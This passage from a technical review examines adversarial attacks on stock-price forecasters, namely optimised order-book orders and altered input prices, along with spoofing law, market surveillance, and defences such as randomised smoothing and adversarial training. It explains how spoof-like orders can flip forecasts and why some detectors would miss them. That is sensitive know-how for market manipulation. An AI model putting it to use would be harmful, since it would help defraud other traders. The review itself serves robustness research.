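The models read 6,000 averages, one for each hundredth of a second over 60 seconds. The attacker can't change each average independently, because an order stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. Goldblum and colleagues therefore wrote a simulation that adds each attack order to all later snapshots until a trade takes place at its price. The simulation then treats the order as filled and removes it.

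Exchange data list orders by rank, such as "second-best sell", but an order has a fixed price. If buyers take all the shares at $9.01, an order at $9.02 moves from second place to first. The simulation therefore converts between rank and price at every snapshot, using a method that lets gradients pass from the forecast back to the individual orders.

The simulation crudely assumes that an attack order is removed at the first trade. Exchanges usually fill orders at the same price in order of arrival, so a new order waits behind earlier ones, and the simulation probably removes many attack orders too early. However, the method avoids the conflicting values that weakened attacks on data feeds, because every forecast uses the same order book.

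### Forecasters barely better than guessing

The data covered the first hour of Nasdaq trading for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, with 20 days per stock from September and October 2019. For each stock, Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a multilayer network and an LSTM on the first 16 days and tested them on the last four. Each model predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

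The nine models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues chose simple models as a test bed, without trying to match the best commercial systems, and they point out that profitable models often beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

Even this small advantage is uncertain. The reported standard error of about 0.5 points assumes 10,000 independent test minutes, but the minutes overlap heavily because they all came from four hours of trading. Four hours contain only 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes, which implies a standard error of at least 1.3 points. With that larger error, the linear models for Ford and Nvidia are within about one standard error of guessing, and the best result, 37.11%, is about three standard errors above it. A correct forecast might also earn nothing, because nobody can trade at the size-weighted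 average.

### What $24,000 of orders did

In the first attack, the software has the correct answer for each minute and adds orders until the model gives a different one. The orders could be worth at most $100,000. For comparison, Goldblum and colleagues also placed random orders worth more than $2 million. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average value of the orders in successful attacks.

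| Stock and model | True book | Random orders | Optimised orders | Value of optimised orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.66 | 34.39 | 16.66 | $26,808 |
| Ford, multilayer | 36.56 | 33.12 | 7.22 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.40 | 35.54 | 21.76 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.41 | 35.03 | 19.53 | $34,513 |
| General Electric, multilayer | 36.87 | 33.65 | 9.87 | $23,853 |
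| General Electric, LSTM | 35.65 | 33.01 | 20.59 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.15 | 37.47 | 28.98 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, multilayer | 35.69 | 34.39 | 27.60 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.11 | 35.88 | 35.56 | $5,327 |

The multilayer network for Ford lost 29.34 points with optimised orders and 3.44 with random ones. The optimised orders made up only 0.4% of the shares in the book. Even if they had all been at the outermost prices, they would have moved the average by less than 0.04 cents over the whole minute.

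Random orders removed the Ford multilayer network's entire 3.23-point advantage over guessing, although Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models withstand such orders. The orders could hardly have lowered its accuracy further, because a model that has lost all useful information is still right a third of the time. The $2 million was also a very large sum for this book, which was worth about $6 million at most if 0.4% of it was worth $24,000.

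Accuracy can fall to 7% only because the attacker knows the right answers and changes just the correct predictions. An attacker who didn't know the outcome would correct some errors while causing others, and accuracy would stay near 33%. Anyone who knew where the price would be in ten seconds could trade on that knowledge instead.

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge this problem and two others. The attack uses data from the end of the minute to choose orders for the start of that minute, and it uses the victim model's exact design and weights. The researchers present the attack as a way to find weaknesses in a model before deployment, not as a realistic threat.

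The dollar figures are the capital an attacker would need if every order were filled. The actual cost averaged less than $1 before fees, measured as the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares by the end of the minute. It was this low because few orders were filled and gains on some offset losses on others. A single attempt could lose much more. If other traders accepted $24,000 of buy orders for Ford, the attacker would own about 2,700 shares and lose $27 for every cent the price fell.

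### Why Nvidia was harder to attack

An Nvidia share cost about $180 at the time and a Ford share about $9, so $100,000 covered 555 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. The optimisation spreads fractions of a share over many prices and times, but orders must be for whole shares, so the software rounds most of the fractions up to one. This rounding soon uses up the budget for an attack on Nvidia because each share is so much more expensive. Nvidia's trading volume was also about a fifth of Ford's, which made each share a larger part of the book.

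The evidence supports the conclusion that this optimisation works poorly when it has to round to whole shares this expensive. It doesn't establish that forecasts for expensive, thinly traded shares are more robust in general, as Goldblum and colleagues suggest. A method that searched directly among whole-share orders might do better, as might an attacker with more money. A ten-for-one share split would also cut the price of each one-share step to a tenth without changing the company or the model.

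### A fixed sequence of orders

The second attack drops all three unrealistic assumptions. Goldblum and colleagues built universal perturbations from orders, aimed at making a model give a chosen forecast, such as "down". Each perturbation is a fixed sequence that specifies how many levels each order should be from the best price, so the attacker doesn't need to know future prices. They computed one sequence on the linear model for Ford and another on the multilayer network, then used both against all three Ford models in the test period.

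The table shows the percentage of eligible inputs for which the model switched to the attacker's target. An input was eligible if the model had classified it correctly and the correct answer was not already the target.

| Victim | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.50 | 11.90 |
| Multilayer | 23.75 | 36.10 |
| LSTM | 31.21 | 40.46 |

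The highest figure, 40.46%, came from a transfer attack on the LSTM that used the multilayer network as a surrogate. The LSTM had seemed the hardest Ford model to attack with its own gradients. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are of little use to an attacker although the model is still vulnerable. A defender who tested the LSTM only with gradient attacks would have overestimated its resistance.

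The percentages are consistent with samples of about 340 eligible inputs per model, so the 40.46% has a standard error of at least 2.6 points, and more if the inputs overlap. There is also no comparison with random orders of the same size, which would have switched some predictions to the target by chance.

The surrogate closely matched the victim, using the same stock, averages and forecast period, much like the models in the transfer test by Nehemya and colleagues. The attacker also has to start the sequence at the beginning of the minute that the model reads. A model that forecasts every second reads a different minute each time, so most of its inputs would contain only part of the sequence or contain it in the wrong position. Goldblum and colleagues did not test such shifts.

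The sequence that produces a "down" forecast consists of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe this in one passage as imitating downward momentum and in another as making the model predict a reversal. The formula supports the second explanation, because sell orders raise the average and buy orders lower it, so the average rises, falls and rises again. A model that predicts a reversal of the last rise will forecast a fall.

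### Traders who do not react

The simulation adds orders to a recording, so other traders can't respond by cancelling orders, changing prices or accepting the new offers. In a real market, they might read the final sell orders as extra supply and lower their own prices. The victim's forecast of a fall could then come true, and the attack would have moved the market instead of causing an error. Other traders could also accept the attacker's orders, which would then stop affecting the model.

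Fabre and Challet offer some evidence that waiting orders affect prices. They trained a small neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to predict how the price would move over the next second. When they added a hypothetical buy order to the inputs, the network generally predicted a larger rise if the order was larger or closer to the best price. They sampled only ten moments for each combination of size and distance. They also placed no real orders, so the results reflect what the network learned from past data and don't establish what an added order would cause.

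Generative models of the order book could supply the missing reactions, because they generate orders one message at a time and can respond to an inserted order. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models by inserting 100 small orders that traded immediately, as an institution does when it splits up a large purchase. In real markets, a purchase four times as large moves the price about twice as much. On AMD shares, the models' results imply 2.5 to 3.6 times as much. The price also moved four to seventeen times too far for the amount traded, and it did not credibly recover afterwards in any model, whereas real prices reverse about a third of the move fairly quickly.

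A simulation built on these models would therefore probably exaggerate the effect of an attacker's trades. The benchmark did not cover orders that wait in the book, which are the ones that matter here, but its control experiment could still show how much of an order-based attack depends on other traders. Nigmatulin and colleagues ran each case twice, once normally and once with the inserted orders hidden from the model, so the difference measured how the simulated traders reacted.

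### Spoofing and the law

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. A trader who wants to sell might place large buy orders so that others see strong demand and pay more, then sell and cancel the buy orders. Spreading such orders over several prices is called layering. Goldblum and colleagues compare their attacks to spoofing because the optimised orders were mostly far from the best price, where spoofers also tend to place theirs.

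The likeness is partly a result of the formula. According to Fabre and Challet, a spoofer's orders have more influence near the best price but are also more likely to be filled there. This trade-off disappears when the model uses the size-weighted average, because the orders furthest from the best price have the most influence and are the least likely to be filled. A firm could restore the trade-off by giving distant orders less weight in the model's input. Goldblum and colleagues did not test this or any other defence.

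Section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in the US. The CFTC (2013), which regulates US futures and swaps, explained how it applies the ban in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority*. An order counts as spoofing only if the trader intends to cancel it before it is filled, so recklessness is not enough. But the regulator does not have to prove that the trader intended to manipulate the market, and a single instance can break the law. Examples include creating a false impression of the number of waiting orders and trying to cause artificial price movements. Cancelling an order in good faith is legal, and a partly filled order can still be spoofing. To distinguish spoofing from legal cancellation, the CFTC considers market conditions and the person's pattern of trading, including which orders were filled.

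Section 747 covers trading on venues registered with the CFTC, so it does not apply to the shares that Goldblum and colleagues studied. For shares, prosecutors can use general securities laws, according to *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a note by the law firm King & Spalding. They must show that the trader already intended to cancel the order when placing it.

The simulated attacker never cancels anything, so the experiment does not show whether such an attack would be spoofing. In practice, an attacker who did not want the shares would have to cancel the unfilled orders. Software designed to find orders that produce a chosen false forecast could then be evidence of its owner's intent.

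### What surveillance looks for

US brokers must review trading for signs of manipulation. When FINRA, an industry regulator, examined their systems, it found that some firms monitored inadequately for spoofing and layering, or set alert thresholds too high or too low to identify meaningful activity (*2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). Others failed to look for patterns over several days, across different customers or across different kinds of alert.

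The last fault matters most for order-based attacks. Orders that make up 0.4% of a book are unlikely to stand out by size, but a universal perturbation repeats the same sequence at the same distances from the best price. An exchange or broker can search for this repetition because it can see which account placed each order, information that researchers using public order-book data usually don't have.

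Fabre and Challet built a detector that works without account names. For each large order, it estimates whether a trader with a genuine $100 order on the other side would expect to gain from adding it. About 2.7 million of the 8.6 million large orders placed over four days in December 2024 (31%) met this test, far too many to treat as a list of offences. Any positive expected gain counts, even though the exchange fee at stake on $100 is only five cents. Fabre and Challet could not measure how often the detector was wrong because they had no known cases of spoofing to compare with.

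Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, inserted artificial spoofing into one day of Nasdaq data from January 2015 for Cisco, Tesla and Intel, so they knew which cases were manipulated. Each case had one genuine order and 10 to 15 false ones spread over five price levels on the other side of the book. The false orders disappeared within about half a second of the genuine order being filled. One network compressed the five-level book, a second combined the result with features such as the speed of trades and cancellations, and a standard anomaly detector then flagged unusual activity.

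The best version caught 95% of the manipulated orders, and 40% of its alarms were correct. With the same second network and ordinary training, the figures were 73% and 24%. But manipulated orders made up 5% of the test data and 0.03% of the training data. The test results imply that the best version flagged about 7.5% of genuine orders. If manipulation were as rare as in the training data, only about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

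Lin and Yang did not test the detector against optimised orders. All the inserted cases followed the same template, so the detector may have learned that template's traces, such as a burst of orders followed by a mass cancellation. Another of their results supports this. The best version scored 0.675 on a combined measure of alarm accuracy and cases caught, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.05. A different network scored 0.609 using only the timing of events and activity at the best prices, without reading the five-level book.

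The orders Goldblum and colleagues computed follow no such template. They are small, include no genuine order on the other side, and often sit near the edge of a ten-level book, beyond the five levels that Lin and Yang's detector uses. A detector meant to protect a forecaster should cover at least as many levels as the forecaster does, and its tests should include orders optimised against that forecaster.

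## Attacks on probabilistic forecasts and smoothing as a defence

A trader pricing an option needs to know how likely each outcome is, not just a single predicted price. Probabilistic forecasters predict a distribution over future prices. Many are generative models, which produce thousands of possible price paths and compute statistics from them. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) shows how to attack such a model by changing its input prices.

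### A forecaster that samples price paths

Their model is autoregressive, meaning that each predicted value becomes part of the input for the next prediction. A small recurrent network reads 241 daily prices, converted to returns, and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for the next day's return. The software draws a return at random from that distribution, feeds it back to the network as if it were real, and repeats this for ten days to produce one possible path. The final forecast is an average over about 10,000 sampled paths. The software needs the samples because the second day's distribution depends on the first day's draw, so the ten-day distribution has no simple formula.

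The model could barely predict the direction of prices. Dang-Nhu and colleagues scored its forecast distributions on a scale where lower is better. For ten-day returns, it scored 1.995 with one path, 1.012 with 100 and 1.002 with 10,000. These scores closely follow 1 + 1/L, where L is the number of paths, as expected from a model that samples from the long-run distribution of returns regardless of recent prices. It did slightly better (0.94 to 0.96) at predicting whether a price would rise or fall by 5% at some point during the ten days, which depends mainly on volatility and is easier to predict than direction.

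### Choosing what to move

Different traders use different statistics of the same paths. In the table, "ratio" means a future price divided by today's price, and π is a price level on the same scale.

| Statistic | Value on one path | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulated return | Final ratio − 1 | Which shares to buy or sell |
| Call option | Final ratio − π, or 0 if negative | What to pay for a right to buy |
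| Put option | π − final ratio, or 0 if negative | What to pay for a right to sell |
| Limit sell | 1 if the highest ratio reaches π, otherwise 0 | Whether to offer shares at a higher price |
| Limit buy | 1 if the lowest ratio falls to π, otherwise 0 | Whether to bid at a lower price |

The attacker picks a statistic χ and a target t, then solves:

minimise the distance between E[χ(y)] and t, subject to √Σ(δᵢ/xᵢ)² ≤ ε

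Here y is a sampled path and E is the average over paths. Dividing each change by its price makes a $1 change to a $100 share price count the same as a 50-cent change to a $50 share price. The budget limits the combined size of the changes. With ε = 0.016, the attacker can change one price by 1.6%, 100 prices by 0.16% each, or all 241 by 0.10% each.

The choice of statistic determines which part of the distribution the attacker has to move. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's return has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. A one-day call option at today's price then has an expected payoff of about 0.80% of the share price. Raising the standard deviation to 2.5% increases the expected payoff to 1.00% but leaves the expected return at zero. A firm that watched only the mean forecast would miss an attack that made it overpay for options by a quarter. However, the stock attacks that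 Dang-Nhu and colleagues report all target the expected return.

### Gradients through random draws

A gradient attack requires estimating how a small change in the input affects the average over sampled paths. If the software draws new random numbers after each change, random differences between the paths can hide the effect.

The reparametrisation estimator solves this by separating the randomness from the model. It writes each draw as:

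y = μ + ση

where η comes from a standard normal distribution that the attacker cannot influence. Take a mean μ of 0.1% and a standard deviation σ of 2%. If η is 0.5, the return is 1.1%. If the attacker raises μ to 0.2% and keeps the same η, the return is 1.2%. The derivative of y with respect to μ is therefore exactly 1 for every draw, and the derivative with respect to σ is η. Ordinary backpropagation carries these derivatives back to the input prices, following each path through its ten days of feedback.

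The score-function estimator leaves the draws alone and asks how the change affects their probability:

∇E[χ(y)] = E[χ(y) · ∇ log q(y)]

where q is the probability density. For the mean of a normal distribution, the last factor is η/σ, so with χ(y) = y each draw contributes η² + (μ/σ)η. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.275 and a draw of −1.5 gives 2.175. The average over many draws is 1, the correct answer, but the standard deviation is about 1.4. With 50 samples, the number Dang-Nhu and colleagues used, the estimate is still uncertain by 0.2, whereas a single reparametrised draw is exact.

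Longer forecasts increase the noise. In a ten-day sum of independent returns, the estimated effect of the first day's mean also includes random variation from the other nine days, and the standard deviation per path rises to 3.3. The noise also depends on how the attacker defines the statistic. If the example used the price ratio instead of the return, which only adds 100% to every value, the standard deviation would rise from 1.4 to about 50. Subtracting a constant from the statistic removes this extra noise.

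In the experiments, the reparametrisation attack succeeded in 16% more cases at a budget of 0.1. However, it would not work directly on the limit-order statistics, which are 0 or 1 on each path. A tiny change leaves almost every path on the same side of the limit, so the derivative on each path is zero even though the probability changes. The score-function estimator avoids this problem because it does not differentiate the statistic. An attacker could also replace the sharp limit with a smooth approximation.

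### Results on S&P 500 shares

Dang-Nhu and colleagues used daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2000, training on three years at a time and testing on the fourth. In one experiment, the software labelled a share "buy" if its expected ten-day return was clearly above the average for all shares, "sell" if it was clearly below, and "uncertain" otherwise. The attack tried to turn all other labels into "buy" and, separately, into "sell". At a budget of 0.1, which allows a 0.64% change to every price, it succeeded about 80% of the time. It first succeeded at a budget of about 0.01.

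The labels are easy to change because the forecasts lie close to the threshold. Dang-Nhu and colleagues divided real outcomes by ten to match the range of the model's predictions. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation is about 6.3% for ten-day outcomes and only about 0.6% for the forecasts. Shifting the forecasts by 0.6 percentage points would reverse most decisions.

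The "uncertain" label offers little protection because it accounts only for the sampling error in the average, which shrinks as the software draws more paths. With 10,000 paths, the margin for this share is about 0.12 points. An expected return 0.2 points above the threshold would count as a clear "buy", although the share would have only about a 51% chance of beating it.

Another experiment measured the returns of a strategy that each day bought the ten shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, the strategy gained 0.96% over ten days, in a decade that Dang-Nhu and colleagues chose for its exceptionally high returns. They report that an attack budget of 0.016 was enough to cause a loss.

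The attacker in this experiment knew the future. For each share, the target was the opposite of the return that the share really went on to have:

t = τ − 0.1 · (r − τ)

where r is the true return and τ the average for all shares. An attacker without this knowledge could at best reverse the model's own ranking, which would turn the 0.96% gain into a loss of the same size. With hindsight, much larger losses are possible. If ten-day returns vary across 500 shares with a standard deviation of 6.3%, the ten best and the ten worst average about 15 points above and below the mean. The experiment therefore establishes that small changes can control the ranking, but its losses overstate what a real attacker could cause.

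Dang-Nhu and colleagues describe their attacker as someone who manipulates the market by buying and selling. Their experiment better matches an attacker who falsifies a data feed, because they edit up to 241 past prices and leave all later prices unchanged. They also attack each input window separately, so the same day can have different false prices in different windows. Speed would not be an obstacle, because attacking a year of test data took about 24 hours on one graphics card, or less than a second per window.

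### Noise as a defence

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, responded with randomised smoothing, which other researchers had developed for image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent random noise to every price in each copy, runs the forecaster on all of them and pools the results. A forecaster that already samples paths can start each path from its own noisy copy. The defender does not have to retrain the model.

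The noise added in smoothing makes an altered price series hard to distinguish from the original. Suppose the noise typically changes each price by 5% and an attacker has changed one price by 0.1%. Noisy copies of the two series then have almost the same distribution, so the pooled forecasts must also be almost the same, whichever forecasting model is used.

Yoon and colleagues call a forecaster robust at a given input if no change within the budget moves the forecast for any future day by more than a set amount. They measure how far the forecast moves with the Wasserstein distance, which here equals the average gap between matching quantiles of the original and changed forecasts. For example, if an attack raises every quantile of tomorrow's forecast by 1%, the distance is 1%.

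Their main theorem limits how fast the smoothed forecast can move. Write λ for the standard deviation of the added noise and G(r) for the smoothed forecast's probability of an outcome at or below r. For a very small perturbation δ:

Wasserstein distance / ‖δ‖ ≤ (1/λ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

Here ‖δ‖ is the combined size of the changes, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the smoothed forecast is itself normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s. An attack of size ε can then move the forecast by at most s · ε/λ. This limit is lower when more noise is added and higher when the forecast is wider.

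The theorem covers only vanishingly small changes, but a corollary covers changes of any size if one limit on extreme forecasts holds for every possible input. A forecaster with bounded mean and variance meets this condition. A model of returns can meet it, but a model that repeats the last price cannot, because its forecast grows without limit as the price does. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) criticise the theorem for covering only tiny changes but do not mention the corollary. Their own bound for several series at once holds for any change but is loose. For ten series, a lemma in the appendix to Yoon and colleagues' paper implies a limit on changes in probability that is about eight times tighter.

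Despite these bounds, smoothing does not make a linear forecaster harder to attack, because averaging a linear model over zero-mean noise gives back the original forecast. The attack on the earlier 100-return linear forecaster would still move its prediction by one percentage point after smoothing. The theorem still holds because the noise widens the pooled forecast, which loosens the bound. Smoothing can reduce only the sensitivity that comes from bends and jumps in the model's response.

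### Protection and accuracy in the tests

Yoon and colleagues tested DeepAR, a sampling forecaster from Amazon, on exchange rates, traffic, electricity use and a mixed collection of daily series. They ran the attack by Dang-Nhu and colleagues against the smoothed model itself, which is the right test. The table gives the error of next-day exchange-rate forecasts as a percentage of the rate. "Noise training" means training the model on data with 10% noise, while smoothing added 50% noise to each input price.

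| Attack budget | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.8 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 17.8 | 28.4 | 35.6 |
| Smoothing | 1.5 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 15.4 | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Noise training | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 20.2 |

Noise training reduced the error more than smoothing did, although only smoothing has a mathematical guarantee. Smoothing alone cut the error by about a sixth at the smaller attack budgets and by less at the larger ones, and adding it to noise training changed little. The likely reason is that DeepAR responds fairly linearly to the exchange rate, so averaging over noise cannot help much.

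The attack budgets are also very large for prices. Even the smallest, 0.2, allows an attacker to change all 120 input prices by 1.8% each, or only the last one by 20%. Changing the last price by 20% would make a forecaster that simply repeats it wrong by about 20%, so the undefended DeepAR model was less sensitive than that forecaster.

The loss of accuracy is large compared with daily moves in exchange rates, which are typically about half a percent for major currencies. Without an attack, smoothing almost doubled the next-day error, from 0.8% to 1.5%, and even the original error was probably too large for the forecasts to predict direction. Noise training also made next-day forecasts worse, although it reduced the average error over the full 30 days from 2.4% to 1.8%. Accuracy over a month may matter to a retailer planning stock, but a trader who acts on tomorrow's forecast would be worse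 off.

Smoothing also damages the forecast distribution. At a budget of 0.2, the attack raised the smoothed model's error by 4.2 points, so it must have moved the mean forecast by at least that much on average. If the forecasts were roughly normal, the theorem implies that their standard deviation was at least 10% of the exchange rate. Options priced from a next-day distribution that wide would be far too expensive.

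On other data, smoothing's effects on accuracy and protection depended on the noise level. Adding 50% noise raised the error of next-hour traffic forecasts by a third when there was no attack. Adding 10% noise made electricity forecasts slightly more accurate when there was no attack, but barely protected them. At an attack budget of 0.2, their error was 16.4% with smoothing and 16.5% without.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a false latest observation, which is closer to what an attacker on a live feed can do. For smoothing, they added noise only to that observation and the forecasts that followed it. When the latest exchange rate was half its true value, smoothing reduced the change in later forecasts from 9.1% to 5.7%, and noise training reduced it to 1.9%. When the latest rate was genuine, however, smoothing increased the change from 0.3% to 2.4%. The false observations they tried were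 all off by at least 50%, which any feed check would catch.

Liu and colleagues extended the tests to a model that forecasts ten series together. Their attacker can alter only the series other than the target. Their example is stocks, where someone might mislead a forecast for one company through the prices of others, but their data came from traffic, electricity, taxis and web pages. On electricity, altering one of the nine other series raised the forecast loss by 20%, and altering five roughly doubled it. Smoothing did little more than the noise training that came with it. When the attacker altered seven series, the model did slightly worse with either defence than with none. A firm that checks only the feed for the share it trades would miss such an attack, so it needs to check every series the model uses.

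### How large a budget noise can certify

A trader mostly wants to know whether an attack could reverse a decision. Smoothing gives a simple answer for any yes-or-no event, such as a rise in the price. If the smoothed forecast gives the event a probability p above one half, no attack smaller than

R = λ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can bring that probability below one half. R is the certified radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that this kind of certificate applies to any classifier without modification. The table gives R as a combined percentage change in the input prices.

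| Noise added to each price | p = 52% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.025% | 0.13% | 0.64% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 13% | 64% |

On the same scale, the fixed perturbation by Nehemya and colleagues is about 0.2%, the smaller budget of Dang-Nhu and colleagues is 1.6%, and Luszczynski's 2% change to each of 100 prices is about 20%. Price forecasts are rarely far from 50%, whereas an image classifier may be 99% sure that a picture shows a dog. The forecasts therefore fall in the left-hand column, where only very heavy noise certifies robustness to a realistic attack.

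In the stock model, for example, a typical forecast is 0.6 points above the threshold with a ten-day standard deviation of 6.3%, which implies a probability of about 54% of exceeding it. To certify this forecast against a budget of 1.6%, the defender would need to add noise of about 17% to every price. This would create false daily returns with a standard deviation of 24%, compared with 2% for the genuine returns. The noise would also widen the forecast and push the probability back towards 50%, so even 17% would not be enough.

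Whether smoothing destroys the trader's signal depends on the model. A linear forecaster keeps its signal because the noise averages out, but it stays as vulnerable as before. A forecaster that relies on finer patterns, such as a small rise after two small falls, loses them once the noise is much larger than the movements. Smoothing cannot distinguish an attacker's small changes from the small market movements that a trading model is meant to respond to.

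Few decisions of the simple trend rule from the one-minute experiment are safe, even with a perfect certificate. The rule predicts "up" if the trend in the last five closing prices is upward. Because it is linear up to the final yes or no, a majority vote over noisy copies always gives the original answer, and the certified radius is exactly the size of the smallest change that would reverse it. The attack changes four of the five prices by 0.067% each, which is 0.13% in Euclidean norm. On random prices with the volatility assumed earlier, only about one prediction in ten has a trend strong enough to give a larger radius. More noise or a better certificate would not change this figure.

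### Newer certificates for forecasts

Research has since produced tighter certificates for models that output numbers. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, criticise earlier methods for guaranteeing that the smoothed output stays near the unsmoothed model's prediction, which nobody uses once the smoothed model is in service. Their certificate is centred on the smoothed prediction. In its simplest form, the radius is:

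R = λ · √ln(1 + t²/C)

where t is the largest acceptable change in the output and C is the variance of the original model's output when its input is noisy. For trading, a natural choice of t is the distance from the forecast to the threshold for an order. The certificate then guarantees that no change smaller than R can trigger the order.

The linear forecaster with 100 returns provides a check on the formula. Suppose its forecast is zero, the threshold is 0.5% and the noise on each return is 0.5 points. C is then 0.25, and the certified radius is 0.42 points. The true radius is 0.5 points, or 0.05 points on each return, so the formula only slightly underestimates it. Zhang and Frank also give a version that uses the length of the smoothed model's gradient, which is exact for a linear model. This version would correctly fail to certify the forecast against the earlier attack, which changed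 each return by 0.1 points.

The certificates are looser on deep networks. When a network estimated the rotation of handwritten digits, the smallest successful attacks Zhang and Frank found were on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius. Part of that gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller perturbations that would also have succeeded. Two of 100 certificates were wrong, because the method estimates C and the gradient from samples. The method also needs thousands of model runs for each forecast. Zhang and Frank tested it on digits and photographs of faces, not on prices.

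The closest recent work on sampled forecasts concerns the movement of pedestrians and cars. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies that nearly all the paths a model samples stay within a safe distance of the path a pedestrian actually took. The certificate covers the whole distribution, not just its mean, but calculating it requires the true future path. A trading firm could therefore use it to audit old forecasts but not to approve a new one. Some models received no certificate when the safe distance was small. To be useful for prices, the safe distance would have to be much smaller than the normal spread of outcomes, so the method would rarely certify anything.

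*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) compares adding noise to a car's recorded positions with adding it to the car's acceleration and steering, from which the software recalculates the positions. The table gives the average error in metres on recordings from German roundabouts, with noise equivalent to 0.25 metres.

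| Model and noise | No attack | Attack of up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, none | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| ADAPT, positions | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| ADAPT, controls | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, none | 0.12 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, positions | 0.34 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, controls | 0.53 | 4.88 |
| Trajectron++, controls, also in training | 0.38 | 1.10 |

Without an attack, adding noise to positions nearly tripled ADAPT's error, while adding it to the controls slightly reduced the error. Returns determine prices much as controls determine positions. Independent noise on each price creates a jagged series in which false rises tend to reverse the next day, unlike the real prices used to train a model. Noise on returns accumulates into a path that looks more like a real price history. Yoon and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies after a reversible transformation of the input, so a firm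 could apply smoothing to returns and keep a guarantee, with the attack budget measured in returns.

The results for Trajectron++ are less encouraging. Smoothing greatly reduced the damage from attacks, but every version of it at least doubled the error on genuine data, despite the abstract's statement that the method does not compromise accuracy. Smoothing may also protect less than the results suggest. In another test, with heavy noise on positions, ADAPT's error was lower under the strongest attack than without one (5.7 metres against 6.6), which suggests that the attacks were poorly matched to the smoothed model.

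Another remedy, diffusion-denoised smoothing, uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the noisy copies before the original model processes them. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), smoothed classifiers often perform poorly because the original model handles noise poorly. Denoising works for photographs because neighbouring pixels are closely related, so the diffusion model can infer what the noise has hidden. Daily returns have almost no correlation with one another, so a denoiser would have little information for separating genuine movements from noise and would probably shrink both towards zero.

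A firm can also limit a forecaster's sensitivity directly. *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) uses the fact that if a model's output never changes more than K times as fast as its input, an input change of size ε moves the forecast by at most Kε. Limiting K requires no noise or sampling, but a model with a small K also reacts weakly to real price movements, so the same trade-off applies.

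## Training models against generated market paths

Unlike smoothing, adversarial training changes a model's weights by fitting them to attacked inputs. Nehemya and colleagues tried this only with fixed perturbations, and such defences are still rare in finance. Zeng and colleagues compared attack studies on price series and bank transactions and found no effective detection or defence in them.

Two recent studies train trading models against an adversary. In both, the adversary changes the simulated market rather than the data feed, so it affects the prices the model receives and the prices at which it trades.

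### The worst-case objective

Both studies solve a version of this problem:

min over θ, max over η in B(μ, δ): E[l(θ; x)], with x drawn from η

θ stands for the model's weights, l for its loss and μ for the distribution of market paths used in training. The adversary replaces μ with another distribution η, which must be within a distance δ of μ. If δ is zero, the formula describes ordinary training. For a trading agent, the loss is minus the profit, so the agent maximises the lowest average profit the adversary can force on it.

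Suppose that a market either stays calm or crashes, and a trader has three strategies:

| Strategy | Profit if calm | Profit in a crash | Average, 10% chance of a crash | Average, 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | $10 | −$20 | $7 | $1 |
| Cautious | $6 | −$4 | $5 | $3 |
| No trades | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the true chance of a crash is 10%, ordinary training picks the aggressive strategy. An adversary that can raise the chance to 30% makes the cautious strategy the better choice, which lowers the trader's average profit in the original market by $2. The two strategies are equally good at 20%, so an adversary limited to 15% would not change the choice. An adversary with no limit would make the crash certain, and the best response would be not to trade. The adversary's limit therefore determines how much average profit the trader gives up for protection.

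Earlier work used adversarial training on market data mainly to improve accuracy. *ASAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) forecasts the trading volume of large Tokyo shares using adaptively scaled adversarial training, which sets a higher perturbation limit for inputs with large values and a lower one for inputs that strongly affect the loss. On hourly data, this reduced a transformer's mean squared error from 0.219 to 0.201, while using the same limit for every input left it at 0.219. An attacker would concentrate on the inputs that most affect the loss, so these limits suit accuracy better than defence. One of the robustness tests was also very easy, because changing the inputs by up to about 0.1% raised even the undefended transformer's error by only 0.01%.

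### What a hedging model does

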